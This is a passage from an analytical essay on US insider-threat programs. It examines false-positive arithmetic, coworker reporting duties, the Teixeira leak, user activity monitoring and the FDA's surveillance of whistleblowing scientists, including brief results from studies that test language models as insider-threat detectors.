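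These figures don't show how many harmless employees gave the same signs. A poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel counts as a bad experience at work, and most people have one sooner or later. Suppose 60 percent of all employees had such an experience over the same period. The 78 percent figure would then mean that spies were only 1.3 times as likely as anyone else to have had one. If one employee in 100,000 is a spy, a bad experience at work would raise the estimated chance that a given employee is a spy to 1.3 in 100,000. A researcher who studies only known offenders can't calculate this ratio, however many offenders the study includes.

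Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to do harm, and that very few employees show every factor. They call the ability to predict who will act "not well established". PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center for personnel security, reached a similar view in 2019. Its director, Eric Lang, wrote that the model describes how insiders turn but doesn't predict who will, which limits its value to policymakers.

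Shaw and Sellers include Manning among their cases. Their entry lists bullying, family breakdown, a diagnosis of gender identity disorder and contacts with hackers, followed by a reprimand for posting a video of a secure facility and a violent reaction to performance counseling. The Army had ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning and psychological advice against deployment. After a demotion and a violent episode, it took away Manning's weapon but did not withdraw access to classified systems. The case supports the argument for early warning, since the Army had good reasons to withdraw that access. But the strongest reasons were things Manning had done, and the Army could have responded to them without treating a diagnosis or an unhappy childhood as a sign of disloyalty. The entry leaves out what Manning objected to in the documents.

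An ordinary whistleblower can match several of the model's factors just by complaining. The dispute with management is a professional stressor, and the arguments that follow are concerning behavior. Shaw and Sellers even include Jonathan Pollard's threat to sue his supervisor among the warning signs in his espionage case. If the employer then retaliates, that counts as the bad organizational response. An analyst who adds up the factors, as Shaw and Sellers suggest analysts might, could give this person a high score that mostly reflects the employer's conduct.

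Shaw and Sellers also describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for spying on executives' messages. Years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Harsh treatment could plausibly have a similar effect on someone who has done nothing wrong, so an agency that uses the model consistently should be especially careful with employees who complain.

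The model has since moved closer to describing dissent. In 2024, Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* added "Social Identity Stress", which arises when an employee's norms conflict with the organization's. His example is anger at public health rules during the pandemic, but the description also fits an engineer who believes a product is unsafe. Shaw called this and other recent additions "useful hypotheses". He also promotes software that scans employees' messages for more anger, blame and victimization than their peers express, and a complaint about retaliation will normally contain all three. More than 2,000 practitioners have trained in the model, and Fordham University's *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk Conference*, scheduled for November 2026, includes two days of talks and a certification course on it.

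### The dispute over prediction

Critics of the lists often cite a scientific review that predates the program, the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It examined programs that look for terrorists through data and behavior. Its committee found no consensus, among scientists or its own members, that any technique of behavioral surveillance or physiological monitoring was ready for use "at all in the counterterrorist context". It recommended using such observation at most as a first screen to decide whom to look at further. The committee added that when investigators don't know exactly which characteristics to search for, they will necessarily draw unwarranted attention to many innocent people.

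Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who served on the committee, also doubted insider-threat programs. He said in the investigation reprinted by Truthout that predicting future leakers "seems even more speculative". Deanna Caputo, a psychologist who worked on insider threats at MITRE, a nonprofit company that advises the government, was trying to make such methods work, but she said that her field had found no "silver bullets" and didn't have any really good profiles of "a bad guy".

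The committee's finding applies only partly to the workplace, because it was about terrorists, whom officials must find among strangers. An employer knows its staff, has years of records on them and can compare a person's behavior this month with last year's. But spies and leakers are harder to pick out in one respect, because their work may look like everyone else's until they pass something on.

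The FBI tested whether an employer's extra knowledge helps. Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013) describes a security conference where Reidy and Kate Randal, the lead researcher on the FBI's insider-threat team, reported the results. The bureau's first system for predicting malicious insiders did worse than chance. Randal blamed bad science, including the field's habit of studying only offenders, so the team began comparing "known bad" insiders with "assumed good" ones. Disgruntlement and workplace problems were less informative than the researchers had expected. Stress from a divorce, inability to work in a team and retaliatory behavior scored high.

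Divorce, which critics call an absurd warning sign, did distinguish the two groups. Disgruntlement, the sign whistleblowers are most likely to show, did so less well than expected. Shaw cites research in which disgruntlement does separate ordinary unhappy employees from riskier ones. However, he defines it more narrowly, as anger, blame and victimization well above the level of one's peers, and he describes the riskier group as people who had shown "insider risk indicators". Such a study can show that some indicators occur together, but not that they lead to espionage.

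The FBI had more success when it compared people's computer use with their own past habits. Reidy's *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI* compared a test group of 65 espionage cases and more than 200 other problem employees with the rest of the bureau's users. The average amount of data leaving the system showed no relevant difference between the groups, but 21 percent of the test group had more than one unusual spike in volume within 90 days, compared with 12 percent of everyone else. The indicator therefore carries some information, but it would miss most of the test group and flag about one in eight ordinary employees. Reidy concluded that predicting rare events such as insider threats "may not be possible", and advised organizations to look for red flags as they happen and to put deterrence first.

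Defenders of the lists reply that early warning lets an organization help people before they do harm. This fits the critical path model, in which intervention can stop someone from progressing toward a harmful act. On this view, even a false positive, an alert about someone who is not a threat, may do some good, because a person going through a divorce may need support whether or not they would ever have sold a secret.

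This is a good argument for watching over people in distress, but it depends on who does the watching. Eric Feldman, a former inspector general of the agency that runs US spy satellites, said in the Truthout piece that the program had removed the "firewall" between employees who seek help and an office that could act against them. Shaw has since urged security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a potential insider threat. That may be sound advice about risk, but it gives employees who hear it a reason to avoid therapy. The argument is also weaker when the warning sign is an attitude rather than a misfortune, because an agency can offer financial counseling to someone in debt, but someone who reports fraud needs the agency to investigate it.

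Better data could settle much of the dispute, but little exists. In *Spy the Lie*, a report from a US national laboratory, Noonan (2018) wrote, "There is no ground truth, there are innumerable variables, and the data is sparse." Greitzer (2013) explained that because real cases are rare, developers often test their tools by checking whether experts agree with them. Experts, however, vary in how they assess the same indicators.

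More recently, researchers have used invented employees, whose guilt or innocence they know because they wrote the story. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 381 ordinary computer logs and four that recorded insider threats. Both models caught all four, but one also flagged slightly more than 10 percent of the ordinary logs, or roughly 40 false alarms for four real threats. Accuracy alone is almost useless for judging such a tool, because a program that never raised an alarm would have classified about 99 percent of the logs correctly.

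*OrgForge-IT* (2026) found an even larger gap between two models in a simulated company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B tied at 0.80 on the main score for reaching correct verdicts, but DeepSeek had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent on ordinary behavior and escalated three people in all, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 percent and escalated 41. A buyer who saw only the main score couldn't have told the two models apart. The paper described a model that succeeds by reviewing every employee as "a review system", not "a detection system". Newer models may well do better.

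Simulations can expose a bad tool, but they can't establish that real spies behave like simulated ones. *HBEE* (2026), which simulated suspicion among AI-driven employees, warned that in a real workplace, patterns that look like an insider threat may reflect illness, family trouble, a change of role or neurodivergence (a difference in how a person thinks, such as autism). It recommended using such alerts only to decide what a human should look into, and never as an automatic reason to act against someone.

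### How many innocent people a good test would flag

Even a test much better than the FBI's would mostly flag innocent people, because real threats are so rare. All the figures in the following illustrative calculation are assumptions, except the approximate number of people with clearances in 2013.

Suppose 50 of 5,000,000 cleared people are real threats, and a test catches 90 percent of the threats while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. The test will flag 45 real threats and about 50,000 innocent people, so roughly one in 1,100 flagged people will be a real threat. If each false alert took an analyst a day to clear, clearing them all would take 200 analysts a working year.

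Now suppose that 25,000 of the cleared people are whistleblowers. Because they share so many of the listed attitudes, assume that the test flags 10 percent of them instead of 1 percent.

| Group | People | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Whistleblowers | 25,000 | 10% | 2,500 |
| Everyone else | 4,974,950 | 1% | about 49,750 |

The test flags 2,500 whistleblowers, or more than 55 for each real threat it catches. Whistleblowers are 0.5 percent of this workforce but almost 5 percent of the false positives. The 10 percent rate is a guess, but even if the test flagged whistleblowers no more often than anyone else, it would flag 250 of them, or more than five for each threat it catches.

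In a company with 5,000 employees and one real threat, the same test has a 90 percent chance of catching that person and flags about 50 others. Threats are 20 times as common here as in the federal example, so each alert deserves more attention. A security team could investigate 50 people with some care, but it could also ruin the reputations of several of them in a company where many of the staff know one another.

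The FBI's measured rates give a much worse result than these invented ones. If an agency flagged everyone with repeated spikes in data volume, and the FBI's percentages held for all 5,000,000 people, it would catch 10 or 11 of the 50 threats and flag about 600,000 others. This shows that an indicator can be informative and still be useless for screening a large workforce. It isn't an estimate of how any real program performs, because Reidy didn't propose using the indicator alone and his test group included people who were not spies.

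### What would change the result

Lowering the false-positive rate would help most, but for half of the alerts in the federal example to be correct, the test could flag only about one innocent person in 110,000. Even a tenfold improvement, to one in 1,000, would mean flagging about 5,000 innocent people to catch 45 threats.

The share of correct alerts would also rise if there were more threats. With 5,000 threats instead of 50, about one alert in 12 would be correct. An agency can also raise the share by widening its definition of a threat. According to Reidy, about a quarter of incidents involved careless employees, which he called the "knuckle head" problem. A program that counts these employees as insider threats will have far more true positives but will be no better at finding spies.

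Requiring a second, independent sign works much better. If an agency acted only when a second, equally accurate test flagged the same person, it would catch about 40 of the 50 threats, and the number of innocent people flagged would fall from about 50,000 to about 500. The effect on whistleblowers depends on what the second test looks for. If it looks for more attitudes and again flags 10 percent of whistleblowers, 250 will remain under suspicion. If it looks for conduct no more common among whistleblowers than among other people, such as opening files unrelated to their work, about 25 will remain.

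These figures hold only if the two signs are independent, and the attitudes and circumstances on the lists often aren't. Retaliation can cause stress, which can strain a marriage, which can lead to debt. An analyst may then count four indicators that all stem from one misfortune. Repeated testing increases the number of innocent people flagged. If a test flags 1 percent of innocent people at random each year, it will flag nearly one in ten of them at least once in a decade.

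*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) mathematically models a version of the two-sign rule for decoys, which are fake files that no one has a reason to open. In the model, a program with one decoy raises an alarm only after the same person has touched it twice. If innocent employees never touch the decoy more than once, the program never flags an innocent person, however long it runs. But it also misses a spy who opens the decoy only once. The paper therefore cautions that removing false alarms doesn't by itself make a detector effective, since that also depends on how often malicious insiders return to the decoy.

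Agencies could also remove attitudes from the lists. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) recommends limiting indicators to behavior at work and excluding personality traits, protected status and personal activities. This would lose some information, because the FBI found that divorce stress did distinguish its bad insiders, but the loss would be small where an agency can observe conduct directly. In the investigation reprinted by Truthout, Gene Barlow, a spokesman for the government's counterintelligence office, was asked about the weakness of behavioral profiling. He gave the example of a suspicious person who repeatedly reads classified documents they should not be reading and seems nervous when someone notices. Most of that example is conduct, which an agency could flag just as well without a list of attitudes.

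## The duty to report coworkers

Software can count downloads, but usually only another person will notice that someone has become bitter about their work or started taking papers home. The federal program therefore depends on coworkers, and officials tell them reporting is a duty. Suppose an analyst notices that a colleague has grown angry about a surveillance project and started staying late to print documents. The colleague may be preparing to sell the documents, collecting proof for the inspector general or trying to meet a deadline. The analyst can't tell which, and doesn't have to know before making a report.

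### How a report reaches the security office

The analyst will have learned about such signs in the program's yearly training. A Defense Department version, *Insider Threat Awareness* from the Center for Development of Security Excellence, adapts a counterterrorism slogan: "If you see or hear something, say something." According to *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), an overview from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, agencies must verify that every cleared employee has taken the training and must promote an internal website with a secure way to report.

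The duty is older than the program. The Pentagon introduced a short rule on coworkers in 1987, and a 1995 executive order on access to classified information extended it across the government, saying cleared employees were "encouraged and expected" to report doubts about one another. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, made reporting mandatory across the government. The U.S. Army's *SEAD 3 reporting requirements aid security, counterintelligence efforts* states that "Reporting is not discretionary." ClearanceJobs' *Am I Obligated to Report My Shady Colleague* (2020) explained that clearance holders "may not have a choice" even if they hesitate for fear of alienating colleagues.

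Employees must report some specific things, such as a crime or the misuse of government computers. But the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, also lists any action that "casts doubt" on whether a person's continued eligibility is clearly consistent with national security. The analyst could reasonably decide that the colleague's anger meets this description. The Army's list includes contact with the media, but only unofficial contact in which a reporter seeks classified or legally protected information. A coworker who sees someone having lunch with a reporter is unlikely to know what the reporter asked for.

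Army personnel report to their designated security office. At a company with classified contracts, reports go to the facility security officer or a designee, according to training slides from FISWG, an industrial security group in Florida. Navy personnel can also send anonymous tips to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) by text, website or phone app. In its leaflet *Espionage*, NCIS tells coworkers that it doesn't expect them to become "armchair security officers or psychologists" or to check the facts themselves, and advises them not to alert the person they suspect.

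The insider-threat program must then document the matter and its response, so even a mistaken report can leave a record. The minimum standards don't require the program to tell the analyst what happened, or to tell the colleague about the report. Secrecy makes sense if the colleague is a spy, who could destroy evidence or flee. But if the colleague was printing documents for a deadline, asking them about it could settle the matter quickly.

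Officials describe early reporting as a way to help, and ODNI's *Full Operating Capability* states that the goal is to let troubled employees keep their jobs "in good standing". An employee deciding whether to report a friend has to weigh that goal against the penalties.

### Penalties for silence

The Defense Department's June 2012 strategy told managers to punish clear failures to report breaches of security rules, including "any lack of self-reporting". McClatchy, which obtained the strategy, reported that employees who kept quiet about coworkers could face penalties as severe as criminal charges. The instruction is narrower than McClatchy's summary, because it doesn't cover a colleague's divorce or bad mood. However, other department documents told staff to watch for "high-risk" and "disruptive" behaviors among coworkers, so an employee might not have known which failures to report could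 be punished.

Agencies now set their own penalties for failing to report. ODNI advises them that the threshold for discipline will vary with the agency and the circumstances. The Defense Logistics Agency warns that failure to comply can lead to administrative action or an "unfavorable security determination", which could mean losing a clearance.

The 2012 strategy also required managers to reprimand anyone who committed a severe breach or revoke their clearance. An employee who had taken a classified file home by mistake therefore risked their career by admitting it and a further penalty by hiding it. A coworker who found out had to report them or risk punishment too. Penalties for silence also encourage people to report anything doubtful, unless they expect a similar penalty for a careless accusation. Kel McClanahan, a national security lawyer, told McClatchy that the only thing officials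 hadn't done was reward people for informing on friends, and that he expected "a $50 reward" to come next.

### What coworkers report and why they stay silent

Nine years before the strategy, PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel research center, studied why employees so rarely reported one another. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) reviewed policies and earlier research, interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies, and held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees at two military installations and an intelligence agency.

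None of the agencies tracked how well its reporting channels worked, so the study relied on estimates and older data, all of which suggested that coworkers reported very little. In 864 clearance revocations from 1998, supervisors provided 13 percent of the troubling information about military personnel and roughly 5 percent of the information about civilians and contractors. Coworkers provided at most about 1 percent. In a separate sample of 4,721 routine reinvestigations, Defense Department investigators who interviewed coworkers got relevant information from them in 1 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for former spouses.

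These figures don't prove that coworkers were hiding much. Most people under routine reinvestigation have probably done nothing worth reporting, and a former spouse knows far more about a person's drinking or debts than a coworker does. To measure how often people stay silent, a researcher has to know what they saw. Wood and Marshall-Mies found that information in whistleblowing research, in a 1992 survey of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment appeals. Of those who had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, half had reported it. The rate varied by offense. Of those who saw someone take a bribe or kickback, 78 percent reported it, though that figure is based on only 23 people. Of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35 percent reported it.

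Participants in the focus groups similarly said they would report a theft of classified material or a colleague who pulled a knife, but not a colleague's drinking, marital problems or state of mind. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. Another estimated that for every reported case involving alcohol or mental health, 100 went unreported. Participants couldn't see how such problems were connected to espionage. They also didn't know exactly what the rules covered, feared ruining someone's career, and expected colleagues to find out who had reported and turn on them.

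Many distrusted the security office as well. Supervisors said it could only grant or remove a clearance, while human resources had milder remedies. Employees complained that they never heard what became of a report, and one said that even an email would help. One supervisor said she had finally brought herself to voice concerns about a woman during a reinvestigation interview, but the investigators dismissed them. The woman had a nervous breakdown soon afterward. The supervisor said she would "think two or three times" before raising concerns again.

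Security officials at each site had invited the participants, who may therefore have been more favorable to reporting than most staff. That makes their reluctance more significant and their assurances that they would report a serious threat less reliable. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy spy in the 1980s, saw him copy a sensitive communications line without permission and knew that he took classified material home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

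Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended limiting the duty to a short list of serious acts and having supervisors refer people with personal problems to counseling. They also wanted security managers to acknowledge reports, explain the outcome where appropriate and keep the reporter's name confidential on request. A 2005 follow-up by Wood, Crawford and Lang, *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, compared the many policies that governed such reports. PERSEREC produced such a list, and *Personnel Security*, ODNI's resource page for agencies, describes the behaviors on it as ones that "require little or no speculation".

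The government never limited the duty to that list. Managers interviewed in 2003 said that most employees thought zero-tolerance policies discouraged people from reporting themselves or others, yet the 2012 strategy made zero tolerance the rule. In PERSEREC (2019), experts were still asking for clearer policy and training based on realistic scenarios. Some also thought that agencies too rarely held employees accountable for not reporting, and that this contributed to underreporting.

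### The Teixeira case

The strongest recent argument for a duty to report is the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman who did computer support for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts. Teixeira posted classified documents to a chat group on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

According to memoranda that prosecutors filed in court, his superiors learned in September 2022 that he had taken notes on classified intelligence, and they told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop looking deeply into intelligence he didn't need for his job. In January 2023 a sergeant again saw him viewing material unrelated to his duties.

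The Air Force inspector general found that members of Airman Jack Teixeira's unit failed to take proper action once they knew he was seeking out intelligence, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. There was no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing it. In the full report, the inspector general found that a few people who knew the most deliberately held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the disclosures would probably have ended months earlier.

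Beginning in September 2023, Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. They removed Colonel Sean Riley from command of the wing and took administrative action against Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led its intelligence group, over the group's culture and compliance with policy. They also permanently removed two already suspended commanders. Some others received nonjudicial punishment, which is military discipline without a trial. The Air Force gave the group's mission to other units.

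The case shows how much harm can result when coworkers stay silent, and it is evidence against the objection that they have nothing useful to offer. But these airmen already had a duty to report and still didn't speak. They feared an overreaction, the same distrust that PERSEREC's focus groups had described 20 years earlier, and harsher penalties might not have reduced it. The inspector general's list of indirect causes also included inconsistent guidance on reporting, weak supervision of the night shift and a failure to pass on the results of clearance investigations. The unit had treated access to a classified system as permission to read everything on it, a mistake that the Air Force could correct without anyone informing on a colleague.

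The unit observed conduct, so a duty limited to a list like PERSEREC's could have covered it. Such a limit would protect dissenters, who may only have argued, but it would protect whistleblowers less well, because some of them copy documents as evidence.

### The critics' case against coworker reporting

In July 2013 the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, compared the program to James Jesus Angleton's Cold War hunt for Soviet spies at the CIA. Over two decades, Angleton's secret squad investigated hundreds of loyal government workers, mostly Eastern Europeans, on tips from a questionable source, ruining many careers without finding a mole. The ACLU warned that the new program repeated this on a far larger scale and would encourage ethnic profiling, retaliation against whistleblowers and personal vendettas, which would overload the system with bad information. It also said many career counterintelligence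 experts thought ordinary employees couldn't identify threats accurately.

The comparison supports only part of this case. It shows that specialists can harm innocent people when they trust a weak tip, and a program that collects tips from millions of employees will receive many weak ones. But Angleton's investigators were professionals, so their failure is weak evidence about untrained observers.

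The evidence is mixed on how well coworkers can spot insider threats. In a 1991 study that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, security managers rated information from coworkers 5.7 out of 10 for usefulness, and information from supervisors 7.1. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, had lied to his supervisors and failed polygraph tests without prompting an espionage investigation. The Navy caught him after a coworker saw him carry top-secret material out of the building. Judging whether an angry colleague will betray the country takes training in psychology that noticing a package does not, and the focus groups said they couldn't make that judgment.

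People can use security reports to act on grudges. One supervisor in the 2003 study said, "Security is the quickest way to get rid of people," because dismissal through human resources could take months or years. The supervisor's example was a man who had pulled a knife, but the shortcut would work equally well against an employee who had complained about the supervisor. Anonymous tips add to the danger because an investigator who doesn't know the source can't ask whether that person has quarreled with the employee being reported. The confidential reporting that Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed would be safer because the security manager would know the reporter's name but the rest of the office wouldn't. Agencies weren't counting malicious reports during the period Wood and Marshall-Mies studied, so it is unknown how common they were.

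Reporting rules can create ethnic bias even when coworkers aren't prejudiced, and prejudice would add to it. The Army's list of reportable matters includes foreign travel, contacts, property and bank accounts, as well as having a roommate who is a foreign national. These are reasonable things for counterintelligence to ask about, but an employee who was born abroad, or whose parents were, will have more of them, so colleagues will have more to report.

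The predicted flood of reports conflicts with PERSEREC's research, which found too few. But that research predates the annual training and the 2012 penalties, both of which could change behavior. If one in 100 cleared employees filed one report a year, a workforce of 5 million would produce 50,000 reports, nearly all about people who pose no threat. The evidence supports a more modest criticism, that vague rules produce the wrong mix of reports. Whitworth's colleagues didn't report his copying. Ilana Greenstein, the former CIA officer, told McClatchy that her orientation taught her to distrust unhappy coworkers, even someone just having a bad day.

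Greenstein worried more about conformity. She predicted that employees who see things differently would stop speaking up, leaving "people who toe the party line". A senior Pentagon official similarly complained about the attention paid to whether colleagues were cheerful or read The Onion, a satirical website, at lunch. McClatchy connected the danger to the groupthink that critics blamed for the CIA's mistaken belief that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. That error came before the program, so it shows how much harm conformity can do, but not that coworker reporting causes conformity.

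### Whether fear of being reported silences staff

If employees keep a concern to themselves because a coworker might report them, they leave no complaint or case file, so surveys are one of the few ways to detect their silence. In 2013 FedSmith, a news site for federal employees, asked its readers about the program. Of those who answered, 65.7 percent would not take part voluntarily, and 54.8 percent said their attitude toward colleagues would change if their agency adopted it. Only 16.8 percent thought it would make the country more secure.

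The respondents to FedSmith's survey were self-selected and answered shortly after Snowden's disclosures had put the subject in the news. Only 7.7 percent said their own agency was carrying out the program, so they were mostly reacting to a description of it. A changed attitude toward colleagues could mean less trust, but FedSmith didn't ask whether respondents would be less willing to report wrongdoing or disagree with a manager.

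The Merit Systems Protection Board asked employees why they hadn't reported wrongdoing. Their reasons included fear of reprisal, a belief that nothing would be done, and uncertainty about what to report. Two-fifths of those who had reported something said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. Yet the share of witnesses who reported rose from 30 percent in 1983 to 50 percent in 1992, which the survey's researchers thought might partly reflect the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989.

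Neither survey isolates the program's effect. The board did its survey almost 20 years before the program began, so some employees would be afraid to speak even if their coworkers had no duty to report them. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after agencies introduced coworker reporting, or compare agencies that enforce the duty strictly with similar ones that don't.

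## Network monitoring, case files and inquiries

When a coworker reports someone, the report goes to an office that can look up much of the agency's information about that person. The Minimum Standards of 2012 require agency heads to give insider-threat staff "regular, timely, and, if possible, electronic access" to records from across the agency. Monitoring software also keeps a running record of what the person does at a computer. An employee preparing a complaint leaves traces in the same records as one preparing to steal, and the program's staff have to tell the two apart.

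### What a program collects

The standards, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes in full, list records from three kinds of office and require monitoring of classified networks. The National Insider Threat Task Force set out in its 2024 guide what the monitoring software must be able to do.

| Source | What the program can see |
|---|---|
| Security and counterintelligence | Personnel security files, polygraph reports, building access records, security violations, travel, foreign contacts, financial disclosures |
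| Computer security | Usernames and aliases, levels of access, audit logs, unauthorized use of removable media, print logs |
| Human resources | Personnel and disciplinary files, payroll and expense vouchers, requests to do outside work, personal contacts |
| User activity monitoring | Keystrokes, images of the screen, the full content of email and chat, data that the user imports or exports |

The standards limit access to personnel records to what "may be necessary" to resolve or clarify an insider-threat matter. The task force's guide lists many personnel records that programs find useful, including wage garnishments, mental health and substance abuse records, and complaints about lateness. It also lists equal opportunity complaints, in which employees allege discrimination.

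Personnel records can clear people as well as incriminate them. A recent transfer may explain why someone has started opening unfamiliar files. A discrimination complaint is much less likely to explain that. An analyst mainly learns from it that the employee has a grievance against management, which many programs already treat as a warning sign. The guide also suggests outside sources, such as records of border crossings, arrests and bankruptcies, credit reports, and some social media.

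Audit logs record events, such as a login, a deleted file, a print job or a download to a thumb drive. User activity monitoring also captures content. The government defines it as the ability to observe and record a person's actions "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". Agencies must use it on classified networks, and some have extended it to unclassified ones. Some agencies also use tools that show an employee's screen almost live.

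Nobody could watch all the activity on a network, so program staff write triggers, rules that produce an alert when certain activity occurs. The task force advises agencies to classify the monitoring plan and keep its details from everyone outside the program, especially the computer staff, who have the widest access and could do the most damage. The advice is sound, but it means an employee can't find out whether a message to the inspector general would set off an alert. The guide recommends that agency lawyers review the triggers, and it reports that several programs have supervisors, peers or outside staff check on the analysts.

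Everyone with a clearance must sign an agreement accepting that the agency can monitor their activity and use what it finds against them in a criminal, security or administrative case. A banner on each network repeats the warning.

### From alert to referral

The task force calls the central office that combines these records a "hub". When a trigger produces an alert, analysts there first check whether the information is accurate and what the circumstances were. If the matter passes the agency's threshold, some programs open a preliminary inquiry. Their own staff or a separate investigative office conducts it and may interview the employee. Under a sample warning in the guide, the interview is voluntary and refusing to answer won't by itself lead to discipline, but the agency may consider the employee's silence as evidence in an administrative case.

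If the inquiry suggests a real threat, the program refers the matter to an investigative office, such as the inspector general or the FBI. Lesser matters may go to human resources or an employee assistance office. Under section 811 of the intelligence authorization act for 1995, an agency must tell the FBI immediately of any sign that someone has disclosed classified information without authorization to a foreign power or its agent. The FBI has powers that most agencies lack, including using surveillance teams and obtaining warrants under foreign intelligence law. Unlike the 2012 definition of insider threat, section 811 distinguishes disclosures to a foreign power from other leaks. A leak to an American newspaper is not on its face a disclosure to a foreign power, but an agency can still refer it to the Justice Department by other routes.

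A program can't use an inspector general's records as freely as print logs. The standards put an inspector general's records in a separate group with law enforcement files and other especially sensitive material, which the program's senior official may have to request specifically. The guide says these requests go to the agency head or another high-level official. It also says that in a number of programs, a higher-ranking official makes the final decision if the inspector general refuses to release information.

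That procedure could conflict with the law that protects whistleblowers' identities. An inspector general may not reveal who made a complaint without that person's consent, unless the inspector general determines that disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation. VanRoekel and Bershteyn (2012) circulated a summary of this rule to agencies from the White House budget office in *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies and Confidential Whistleblower Disclosures*. The statute leaves this decision to the inspector general, so a superior who overrules a refusal to disclose may be ordering something unlawful.

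The program can still use its case files after an inquiry closes, and the task force describes them as valuable for putting later behavior in context. A second alert may then look more serious because of the first, even if a deadline or a misunderstanding explained the first. Some agencies are also making agreements to exchange insider-threat data on people who have worked for, or applied to, another agency, so an employee's next agency may see the file.

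### An employee preparing a lawful complaint

Suppose a contracts officer at an intelligence agency suspects that the agency has paid a company twice for the same classified radar. The officer has a clearance but doesn't normally work on radar. Over two weeks the officer searches another division's contract files, prints 200 pages one evening, and drafts a complaint to the inspector general on an office computer. The officer also emails a congressional committee aide to ask how to submit classified evidence. The email contains no classified information, and the printed pages stay in an office safe.

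| What the officer does | What the software records | How a thief might leave the same record | Facts that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches another division's files | Searches outside normal duties | Looking for anything worth selling | Whether the files all concern one contract |
| Prints 200 pages in the evening | A bulk print job after hours | Preparing papers to carry out | Whether the pages are still in the safe |
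| Emails a congressional aide | A message to an outside address | Contacting a buyer | Who owns the address, and whether the message contains secrets |
| Drafts a complaint | Long notes about a classified project | Writing a summary for a buyer | What the draft says and whom it addresses |

No single row would worry a careful analyst much, but the combination might. The personnel file could deepen the suspicion. If the officer first raised the double payment with a manager and then received a bad performance review, the file will show an employee with a grievance who has begun collecting documents. Because spies are so rare, as the earlier calculation showed, the analyst should still expect an innocent explanation.

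Reading the officer's draft and email is the surest way to tell whether the officer is a whistleblower or a thief. It would clear the officer of theft within minutes, but the agency would also learn who was about to complain, and about what. Monitoring that captures content therefore distinguishes whistleblowers from thieves better than a print log does, but it is much worse at protecting whistleblowers' confidentiality. Asking the inspector general whether the officer has made a complaint creates the same problem.

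Other facts reveal less. Without opening the files or the email, an analyst can see from the file names that all the searches concern one contract, and from the email address that the recipient works for Congress. A security officer can check that the pages are still in the safe. An employee preparing a lawful complaint seldom needs concealment, so the analyst could also look for signs of it, such as an attempt to disable the audit log. None of these checks is conclusive, because a spy might also be interested in a single radar, and a whistleblower who expects retaliation might try to hide.

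If the officer took the classified pages home and kept them in a kitchen drawer, however, an alert would be correct, because that breaks the rules whatever the motive. The alert still wouldn't show that the officer intended to give the pages to anyone.

### The monitoring of scientists at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated real employees much as the example describes. From 2007, scientists at its center for medical devices complained that managers were approving unsafe products, including devices for detecting cancer. They took their concerns to Congress, President-elect Obama's transition team and the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects government whistleblowers from retaliation. In March 2010 the *New York Times* reported, based on internal documents, that managers wanted to approve a General Electric scanner for colon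 cancer screening over scientists' objections. The company's lawyers complained to the FDA that someone had disclosed its confidential application.

On April 22, 2010, six days after the date of the lawyers' letter, a contractor remotely installed a program called Spector on the laptop of Robert Smith, a medical officer whom the article had quoted. It took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke. *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a report by Republican staff of the House Oversight and Senate Judiciary Committees, found that the contractors had received no legal guidance. The people running the monitoring thought anything that touched a government computer was "fair game". They recovered deleted files from personal thumb drives that scientists had plugged in.

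Spector collected messages to Congress, to the Office of Special Counsel and to the scientists' lawyers, as well as draft complaints with editing notes in the margins. In June the contractors sent the FDA an interim report on Smith. It sorted people into "primary", "secondary", "ancillary" and "media outlet" subjects, according to *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), an investigation by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department. The ancillary subjects included a member of Congress and congressional staff. By the end of June the FDA was monitoring four more scientists, partly because of their emails with Smith.

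The FDA didn't renew Smith's appointment when it ended in July 2010. Three of the other four scientists also lost their positions, though one later returned temporarily. In May 2012 a contractor preparing the surveillance records for printing put about 80,000 pages on a public website, where they stayed for six days. The paperwork for the job had wrongly indicated that the files contained no personal or sensitive information.

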